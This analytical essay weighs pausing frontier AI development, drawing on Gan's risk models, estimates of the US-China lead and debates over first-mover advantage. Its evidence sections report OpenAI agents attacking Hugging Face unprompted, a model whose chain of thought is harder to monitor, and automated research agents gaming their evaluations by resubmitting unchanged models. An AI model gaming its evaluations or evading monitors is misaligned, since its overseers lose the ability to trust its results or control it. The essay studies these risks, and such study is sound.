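| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Later hazard removed by a month of research | Chance after a 12-month pause |
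|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 4% |
| 75% | 8.3% | 40% |
| 75% | 0.9% | 72% |
| 75% | none | 76% |

Few people are certain which of these worlds they live in. Someone might give a 50% probability to the world where the danger is 10%, and 25% to each of the two worlds where it is 75%, one where research works well and one where it doesn't work at all. Averaged over these worlds, a year's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 12 percentage points. Nearly 9 of those points come from the world where alignment is hard but solvable, so a person can think that world is unlikely and still favor a delay mainly because of it.

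How developers use a pause matters as much as how long it lasts. In Gan's scenario, they normally devote 5% of their computing power to safety research and half to making AI more capable. If they move that half into safety research for the year, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual and the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%. If all computing power goes to serving customers instead, they learn only what they can without dedicated computing, such as by studying systems already in use, and the same formula gives a 57% chance. A law that only forbids larger training runs could lead to either outcome.

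Gan's analysis can also be used to estimate how hard alignment would have to be to become infeasible. Suppose a government wants to keep the chance of catastrophe below roughly 5% in any month and will accept finishing at most 12 months late, which leaves 30 months in all. Without safety knowledge, the strongest system would have a state hazard 57 times the permitted level, so research has to halve it almost six times. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

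That 57% is a minimum that leaves no computing power for development. Gan constructs a policy that works from 69% upward, in which developers do only safety research for a year and then follow their original path with a smaller share of a computing supply that has grown fourfold. At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers get no computing power for two and a half years. A problem that can't be solved with one year to spare might be solvable with two, so the size of the lead, which the next section examines, partly determines how hard alignment is in practice.

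As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, so nobody knows which side of these limits the world is on.

### What changes when a rival keeps going

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) adds a rival country to the single-developer case. The rival starts six months behind and accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's usual rate. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, slightly above the earlier 75% because the rival adds its own danger. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and puts the freed computing power into safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and they follow from the model's inputs, including the assumed 75%.

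The rival's cooperation lowers the risk by only two points because the rival needs the whole year to reach the leader's paused systems, and Gan assigns no hazard to the weaker AI that it builds on the way. An agreement mainly allows a longer pause. After 12 months, the rival would overtake a leader that kept pausing alone, but two countries that pause together can continue for longer. If they pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% or 79%, depending on what happens once one of them finishes.

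| | The first country to finish ends the danger | The danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The lower figures hold only if the winner removes the danger from both countries, for instance through some defensive intervention. Otherwise the rival continues its own, less safe program until it finishes too. For the 24-month pause, this assumption changes the figure by 72 percentage points, about as much as the pause itself does when the assumption holds. The 7% figure therefore also depends on what the first superpower with such AI could and would do with it.

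If the danger continues after the first arrival, spreading safety knowledge becomes more valuable. In that case, a one-sided pause by the leader leaves a 94% risk. The risk falls to 62% if the rival learns about safety at the leader's normal rate, and to 47% if the rival continues its own slower research but adopts half of the leader's progress. Sharing safety results could therefore be worth more than several months of delay, and it might also be easier to agree on.

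A pause helps less if the climb is slower. If the climb takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 26% instead of 7%, even if the first arrival ends the danger.

Gan assumes that a fixed 5% of computing power goes to safety when countries race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that trying to reach AGI first could start a race to the bottom in safety practices and the rules that govern them. If so, racing would displace safety work as well as leave less time for it, and would be more dangerous than Gan's figures suggest.

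### Should a pause wait for better systems?

The usual objection to pausing early is that safety researchers need capable AI to study. Belrose thought that theorizing before such systems existed had led the field into dead ends and done more harm than good. Daniel Filan replied that some of this early work, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, got important things right and even anticipated the direction of later research. Amodei's claim that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now is a milder version of Belrose's point. On this view, six months just before AI becomes dangerous are worth more than six months much earlier.

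Alexander reports a second argument for waiting to pause, called compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends developers could jump ahead instead of advancing in small steps that they can test and correct. Pausing too early might replace gradual progress with sudden progress just when AI becomes dangerous.

Developers who wait to pause may not recognize the right moment. In Gan's full-speed scenario, capability rises slowly for more than a year, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months, which also contain three-quarters of the danger. A month of extra delay, with safety research continuing as usual, stops reducing overall risk at about month 15.9 of 18. By then the existing system is itself dangerous, and most of the hazard that new knowledge could prevent has already passed. If a government planned to pause at the last safe moment but misjudged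 it by a few weeks, pausing could be more dangerous than continuing.

Gan also directly tests whether waiting for better research conditions helps. In each case, developers pause for 12 months, move their capability research into safety, and then resume their earlier path.

| How safety research changes during the climb | Best month to begin the pause | Chance of catastrophe if it begins at once | Chance if it begins in the best month |
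|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity triples | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Early knowledge loses half its value | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Both | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even when waiting is best, it gains only three points. Gan's analysis starts when AI has already automated software engineering, which is very late by the standards of the 2023 debate. The result therefore favors pausing at the start of the final rise in AI capabilities over pausing near its end, but has no bearing on whether a pause in 2023 would have been useful. Amodei could accept it without changing his position.

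Gan's work also does not resolve the worry about compute overhang. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a developer that has paused for a year can follow its old path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the surplus for safety research, but a developer that fears a rival may use it to go faster instead. Step hazard in the model depends on the distance climbed and not on the speed, so the model leaves out what makes an overhang frightening, which is that a sudden jump may be more dangerous than the same gain in small steps.

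The case against slowing down late is stronger when the leader has a rival. Gan considers a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk of catastrophe and makes it slow down only when it reaches the cap. In this scenario, compared with no restraint, the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own program from 75% to 65%. But if the rival races, the chance for the world as a whole rises from 80% to 97%. The cap takes effect near the end, so the leader spends longer at a dangerous level of capability while the rival, which has less safety knowledge, catches up.

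### What the evidence of 2026 shows about the danger

Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for the chance of a catastrophe, and that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%. Both are far below the AI Futures Project's 75%, although that figure assumes that the climb happens and happens fast. None of these numbers measures what a delay would achieve. Katja Grace and colleagues published the survey medians in 2025, but their 2,778 respondents answered in 2023, and Samotsvety's forecast dates from 2022, so both predate the systems that people argue about now.

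In a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model in June 2026, rated alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. It also rated the risk from Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable model on general release, as very low.

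Zvi Mowshowitz finds the series more worrying in *Claude Opus 4.8*, his commentary on that model's system card. In the card, Anthropic again called the risk very low, but higher than it was before the Claude Mythos Preview model. Mowshowitz argues that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so risk is rising, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence against this.

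If Anthropic's ratings are right, then *w*, Gan's term for the hazard of standing still with today's systems, is small. But *A*, the hazard still to come, could be large. A low *w* means that waiting adds little risk, so anyone who expects much more dangerous systems later can cite the same ratings in favor of a pause. The ratings support haste only if there is some reason to think that stronger systems will be about as safe, and tests on weaker systems can't establish that.

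The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is harder to reconcile with the view that alignment is easy. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, tighten network controls, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. Some larger training runs stayed paused longer, and one restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

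According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman explained the decision by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. The two companies that are perhaps best placed to judge the danger thus disagreed publicly about whether they needed more time.

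The pause is a small real example of what Gan models, since developers stopped and spent the time on safety. But the list of controls that engineers added doesn't show how much hazard they removed. Most of the work concerned containment, which may hold today's agents and fail against stronger ones. The attack shows that present systems can cause large-scale harm without being told to, but not how often stronger systems would, or whether they would want to escape human control.

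OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, its most aligned to date. In the company's evaluations, it was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions and stay within its authorized scope, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. But it is also harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer. OpenAI lists safeguards that include monitoring everything the model does, including its chain of thought, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. If better scores come with less readable reasoning, researchers will have fewer ways to tell whether a stronger model has good aims or merely performs well in tests.

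### What the evidence shows about the value of time

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, come closer to measuring how fast safety research can go. Their experiment covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, proposing ways to train a small language model to behave better, and learning from one another's results. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single processor. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model. An evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

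For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test they had not been working toward. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas on seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents produced something better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

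The comparison favors the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The better results also fell short of solving the problem. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

Another test is more relevant to systems stronger than today's. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This suggests that an AI can help align a somewhat stronger successor, at least against failures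 that people already know how to test for. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer.

Both sides can use these results. Supporters of restraint can cite them as evidence that a pause would achieve something, since the research turned computing power into measurable improvement within days. Supporters of speed can answer that work done in hours doesn't need a pause of years, and that better agents would do it even faster. The case for speed is weaker where failures only appear after an AI has worked independently for days, because each experiment then takes much longer. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. They also didn't check whether their gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

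Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a better score by chance. None of these methods became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. More capable agents might, and the monitors would have to catch them.

Automated researchers could mislead their developers without intending to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets sabotage aside and argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise because they rest on judgments that people can't easily check. Agents could then produce work that looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither they nor humans notice. The developers would be confident of success, whereas if they had found no solution, they would at least know they had failed. They would know less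 about safety than they believed, and might end a year's pause by building a system as dangerous as it would have been without the pause.

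## How large is the lead, and would it survive a slowdown?

Gan's results for a country that pauses alone assume it starts six months ahead of its rival. The value of pausing alone therefore depends partly on how large the American lead is and how quickly it would disappear if the United States stopped or slowed down.

### Whose lead, and in what?

Companies can be close in AI capability while their countries are far apart. The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, scores 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, scores 156.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released two weeks after that, scores 157.7. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, so the two companies were practically level. Either could have fallen behind the other by pausing for a month, even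 if China had been years behind both.

Another common comparison is between closed models, which developers keep on computers they control, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so how far they trail closed models is a rough guide to how far China trails the United States. It is only rough because OpenAI has released open-weight models too, and Chinese companies seem to be moving toward keeping their best models closed, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for a larger American lead.

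A country can be ahead in capability, in compute (the chips that train and run models) or in deployment (how widely its companies, government and customers abroad use AI). Anthropic considers capability the most important, but thinks China could make up for somewhat weaker models by deploying them faster.

### How far behind are the followers?

Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. For each day up to 28 May, Epoch took the strongest open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average gap in capability was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

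The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April, on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models only two months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at hacking. It puts the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for those released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from this about other capabilities.

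Much of the disagreement remains even when everyone tests the same model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI (2026) separately rated it similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched a model much newer than GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks.

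| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The type of task explains part of the spread. AISI's narrow tasks test single skills, such as finding a weakness in a program, while its simulated attacks require a model to plan and carry out dozens of steps on its own. Open models did worse on the long attacks, although AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

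The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see a benchmark in advance. DeepSeek V4 matched the best American model on one mathematics competition, at 96%, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private software test that CAISI built. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside providers, which may run the models badly. This is less likely to explain CAISI's eight-month estimate, since CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud chips at the recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores.

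Finally, the estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows from four months to six.

Most of these results fit a gap of four to eight months, the same range that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave earlier from outside data. The true gap may be larger because American companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April.

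All of these figures measure which older model the follower now matches, but a government planning a slowdown needs to know how long the follower will take to match today's best. That could take longer if the best models have just made a jump. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, and it does not predict whether open models will repeat them. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It had overtaken the best earlier open model within weeks but was still far behind the best American models of the spring.

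### Leads in compute and deployment

Estimates of the compute gap are less reliable. According to an analysis of company roadmaps that Anthropic cites, Huawei's chips will supply only 4% as much processing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. This comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, which would widen the gap, and the American chips that Chinese developers smuggle in or use in foreign data centers, which would narrow it. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if it tightened its restrictions. Both figures come second-hand from a company that campaigns for tighter controls.

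A large advantage in compute doesn't produce an equally large advantage in capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a seventh as much training compute as GPT-5, the model it matched in CAISI's tests, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Followers need less compute to reach a known level of capability because methods improve. Amodei estimated in early 2025 that the compute needed was falling about fourfold a year, which would explain a factor of about 2.7 of the sevenfold difference over the eight and a half months between the two models. DeepSeek's own innovations, copying from American models or an error in the estimates could account for the rest.

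In deployment, the follower's main advantage is price. AISI calculates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cheaper models are less capable, and Anthropic reports that businesses still use Chinese open models less than the leading closed ones. But someone who worries mainly about which country's AI the world will use could find the American lead less reassuring than it looks on the ECI.

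### From a lead to catch-up time

How long a leader can stop depends on the catch-up time, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. For a leader that is six months ahead, this is not necessarily six months. Gan derives the catch-up time from the two ways a follower advances, its own research and diffusion. Diffusion is learning from the leader, for instance through published methods, former employees or the leader's own models.

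Write *g* for the gap in capability, *a* for the progress a follower makes each month through its own research, and δ for the fraction of the gap that it closes each month through diffusion. In the simple version, *a* and δ stay constant, and the derivation goes as follows:

1. The follower advances by *a* + δ*g* each month. If it is keeping pace with the leader, the leader moves at the same speed, so the lead in months is *g*/(*a* + δ*g*).
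2. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks by *a* + δ*g* each month. The follower's own research removes a fixed amount, but diffusion removes a fixed share of what is left, so it contributes less and less as the gap closes.
3. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time, *T* = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δ*g*/*a*), where *g* is the gap when the leader stops.

Now let *f* be the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion just before the leader stops. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves an expression that depends only on *f*:

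*T*/lead = ln(1/(1 − *f*))/*f*.

For example, suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides advance by one unit a month, so the gap is six units. Of the follower's monthly progress, 0.8 units come from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. After the leader stops, the follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months. By then diffusion adds only 0.4 units a month, and the second half takes more than eight months. Catching up takes 12 months in total, twice the original lead. The next table gives the result for other diffusion shares.

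| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time for a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 94% | 18.0 months |

A leader whose rival mostly copies can pause for longer than its lead suggests, because the rival soon runs out of things to copy once the leader stops. In Gan's full model, in which both sides speed up over time, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion and catches up in 12 months.

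Those 12 months, however, are an input to Gan's calculation, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a finding. Gan took a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion they imply. The project's worked example also supplied the earlier hazard figures. The lead agrees well with 2026 measurements, but nobody has measured the diffusion share.

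The estimates of compute give some reason to doubt it. The numbers fit only if the follower's own research is as slow as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a country with an eleventh of American compute would do its own research at about 30% of American speed, not the 13% in the calibration. Interpolating between Gan's results for stronger followers suggests that such a country would catch up in about nine months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would make up a six-month lag in only 4.4 months, even without diffusion, because it would have more chips than the leader had six months earlier. So catch-up time can be shorter or longer than the lead.

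### What if the leader slows down instead of stopping?

Suppose the leader advances by *v* units a month. The gap then changes by *v* − *a* − δ*g* each month and moves toward (*v* − *a*)/δ. If *v* is smaller than *a*, this level is negative and the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader reaches its goal first. Otherwise, the follower never overtakes. So to stay ahead, the leader only has to match the progress that the follower makes through its own research, not the follower's total speed.

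Slowing down shortens the time a leader can later stop completely, even if it stays in first place. In the example above, a leader that slows to half its normal speed stays ahead indefinitely, but its lead shrinks from six units toward about two and a quarter. At that point, it could stop for only about seven months instead of 12.

In Gan's full model, a leader that normally spends half its compute on making AI more capable can cut that share to 0.86% and stay ahead. If it cuts the share to 0.5% and spends a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The 0.86% minimum is low, again, because the follower is assumed to be weak on its own. If the follower had an eleventh of the leader's compute, the minimum would rise to about 4.5%, which would still be a drastic slowdown. Staying barely ahead is not the safest choice in the model, because it gives the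 follower's less careful program more time to cause a catastrophe.

Being overtaken also doesn't always mean losing the race. In one of Gan's cases, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower continues at full speed. The follower passes the leader's old level, but then has nobody ahead to learn from. The leader's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, and after restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6. A country with far more compute could therefore stop for much longer than its rival needs to catch up if all that matters is who reaches that point first, but not if the rival could do serious harm during a temporary lead.

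### Extending a lead or spending it

In an early-2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might use six months of that lead to make its AI safe and still be first. If the two countries were level, he said, each would have to fear both that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other country would become dominant. He called this "a very bad dilemma where there are no options." Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more care the further ahead it is.

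According to Amodei, a country can stay ahead by moving faster or by holding its rival back. Moving faster leaves less time for care, which partly defeats the purpose of staying ahead. He therefore preferred chip export controls, which he thought could widen the lead without forcing the United States to hurry, though he admitted the plan might be futile.

He imagined a much larger lead than testers measured a year later. A quarter of a four-to-eight-month lead is only one or two months. In May 2026, Anthropic said American models were "at least several months" ahead and hoped that new policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

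The formula can also be used to calculate how much a stop would reduce the lead. The table uses the same example, a six-month lead with 80% diffusion, and shows how far ahead the leader would be when it restarted.

| Length of the stop | Lead on restarting |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 1.9 months |
| 9 months | 0.8 months |
| 12 months | none |

A leader loses ground fastest in the first months of a stop, because diffusion is strongest while the gap is wide. A leader with a two-year lead and the same diffusion share would still be more than 18 months ahead after a six-month stop. Amodei's plan therefore seems to leave a comfortable margin with the lead he imagined, but the same stop would use up more than two-thirds of the current lead.

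Export controls and measures against distillation both affect how long a lead lasts. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In Gan's terms, measures against it lower δ, and chip controls lower *a* or its rate of growth. Gan starts from a catch-up time of 12 months and changes one input at a time:

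| Change to the follower | New catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Growth of its research capacity falls by half | 13.3 months |
| Its own research slows by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion falls by half | 14.9 months |

None of these provides more than three months right away. The effect on the lead can be larger, but it takes time. In the simple example, halving diffusion would eventually double the lead from six months to 12 if the leader kept going at full speed, but after the first year the lead would be only a little over nine months. Stopping during that year would lose much of the gain, so a leader can't fully extend its lead while using it to pause.

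The United States can use its lead over China to slow down only if the main American developers slow down together. They are so close to one another that a company that stops on its own would lose its position to a domestic competitor long before China caught up, so each has reason to keep going. Amodei's answer in 2025 was that a law can bind all American companies at once, whereas nothing comparable binds both the United States and China.

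### Why a near date helps and hurts the leader

If AGI is close, even a small lead may last until someone builds it. In 2025, Amodei expected that Chinese chips could become competitive over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. On that view, the United States needs its advantage to last only a few more years. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 has much less reason to care who is six months ahead in 2026, since the order could change many times before AGI arrives.

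Accelerating progress also makes a fixed lead in time more valuable. In Gan's 18-month full-speed climb, a six-month lead amounts to about 6% of the distance at the start and about 71% when the leader finishes.

The same near date makes the lead harder to use. Export controls have less time to widen it, and the remaining safety work doesn't shrink just because AGI is near. If that work takes two months, a country six months ahead can pause, do the work and still be about four months ahead. If it takes a year, a country that pauses alone will be overtaken unless its rival depends on diffusion as much as Gan assumes, and even then the rival will have caught up by the time the country restarts.

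## Does it matter which country or company builds AGI first?

A lead is worth protecting only if building AGI first would bring the leader something important. Bessent's remark that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have superintelligence combines four claims, and each could be false even if the other three are true:

1. The first country to build AGI gains a large advantage.
2. The advantage lasts, because rivals can't catch up or undo it.
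3. The winner controls its AI.
4. The winner uses it better than the loser would have.

The first three work like a discount on the fourth. Someone might give the first claim a 70% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 60% if both are. All three then hold with a probability of 21%, so this person should count only about a fifth of the difference between a world that the United States dominates and one that China dominates. (Governments would also care about smaller gains, such as a few years of higher income, which this calculation leaves out.)

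### The case that it matters

The strongest version of the first two claims is that AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom, who coined the term, meant enough superiority for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject racing but set out the reasoning behind it. AGI could automate most or all labor, and large numbers of AGI systems working together could greatly speed up economic growth and technological progress. The country that owned them would turn its wealth and technology into military superiority. All this could happen fast if there were also an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one.

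Aschenbrenner thinks it matters who builds AGI first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He thinks a lead of months could be enough, because in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he fears that a Chinese victory could lead to a stable totalitarian regime ruling the whole world.

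Some formal models assume that being first is decisive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets the second mover's payoff at about zero, which Roussel and colleagues treat as only the extreme case.

Anthropic's *2028* makes a case that it matters who builds AGI first, without assuming that the winner would dominate the world. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 and describes two scenarios that could hold that year. In the first, Washington has tightened chip controls and hindered distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democracies use that time to secure their computer networks and write the rules for AI. Most of the world runs on American systems, and Washington has the leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance.

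In the second scenario, Washington has not acted and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has adopted them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have broken further into other countries' infrastructure, and cheap Chinese models running in Chinese-built data centers have given Beijing influence over many poorer countries.

In the second scenario, the United States still has slightly better models, but China does well by staying close and adopting AI quickly, without being the first to build anything. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won permanently. It therefore argues for a long lead, which conflicts with Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Anthropic's second scenario also resembles the present, since most measurements put the American lead at four to eight months.

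### Would the first to arrive dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. Suppose AI passes through numbered levels. A country at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15, but it might have no such power over a rival at level 29. The leader's power then depends on how far ahead it is, and a follower can keep that gap small by copying the leader.

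A defender of Aschenbrenner's view can answer that when progress speeds up, as in Gan's full-speed scenario, a short lead in time may still be a large lead in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country has a decisive advantage. This reply works only if alignment is hard. Otherwise, the worry remains that one country could suddenly pull far ahead.

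Turning better AI into military power also takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Those weapons have to be manufactured, and robotics has progressed slowly.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AGI to bring real but limited military gains because war is too competitive for intelligence alone to bring easy victories. Armies avoid being predictable, so no plan works every time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a successful deception, and the Allies could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have identified that plan as the best available gamble, but it could still have failed.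 In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. An army that used AGI would also keep losing equipment and could replace it only as fast as factories could produce it.

Even a crushing victory might not make the losing side obey. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

Weisiger's examples are less reassuring about superintelligence than about AGI. They involve human opponents who could understand and copy each other's innovations, but a country facing something far more capable than any human may not be able to do so. His confidence in nuclear deterrence also depends on warheads remaining easier to hide and launch than to find and stop. The occupiers of Afghanistan and Iraq needed local people to police and govern for them, but a conqueror that could automate much of this work would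 need fewer collaborators. Weisiger makes a strong case that the first AGI would not immediately give its owner control of the world, but he can't rule out that its successors would.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also put their doubts into a payoff table, but the doubts change the result less than the paper claims. The table starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if both restrain, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone restrains. The dangers of a race lower the 2 to 1, and doubts about domination lower the 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly right, because a country would now do equally well by racing or restraining if its rival restrained. But it would still do better by racing if its rival raced, so it should race if it has even the slightest doubt that its rival will restrain.

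That would change only if the payoff from racing alone fell below 3, or if restraint made the rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for the second possibility. They also leave open whether human extinction would be so much worse than a rival's victory that a country shouldn't race even if its rival does. The doubts about domination are not enough to support the argument by themselves.

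### Would the advantage last?

Coming second has advantages too. In *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern considers what would happen if the United States built AGI a year or two before China. Other countries would then know that AGI is possible and have a better idea of how to build it. They could borrow, imitate or steal the first one, and they would have a strong motive to hurry. Gwern compares China's position to that of the carmaker BYD, which followed Tesla, and argues that followers make the money even if pioneers are remembered for being first.

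A rival could erase a lead overnight by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose highest level can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. AI companies generally reach level two or three and are unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. A thief would still need the skill to run and improve the stolen model, and many chips to use it widely. If the leader's AI were improving itself rapidly, a month-old copy might already be far behind.

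Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when a lead fades and when it grows by itself. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and a leader is ahead of a follower in two ways, by a technology gap *X* and a deployment gap *Z*. Imitation closes the gaps at yearly rates *r* and *s*. But the leader learns from deploying its AI, which widens the technology gap with strength β, and better technology helps it deploy more, which widens the deployment gap with strength ρ:

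change in *X* = −*rX* + β*Z*

change in *Z* = −*sZ* + ρ*X*

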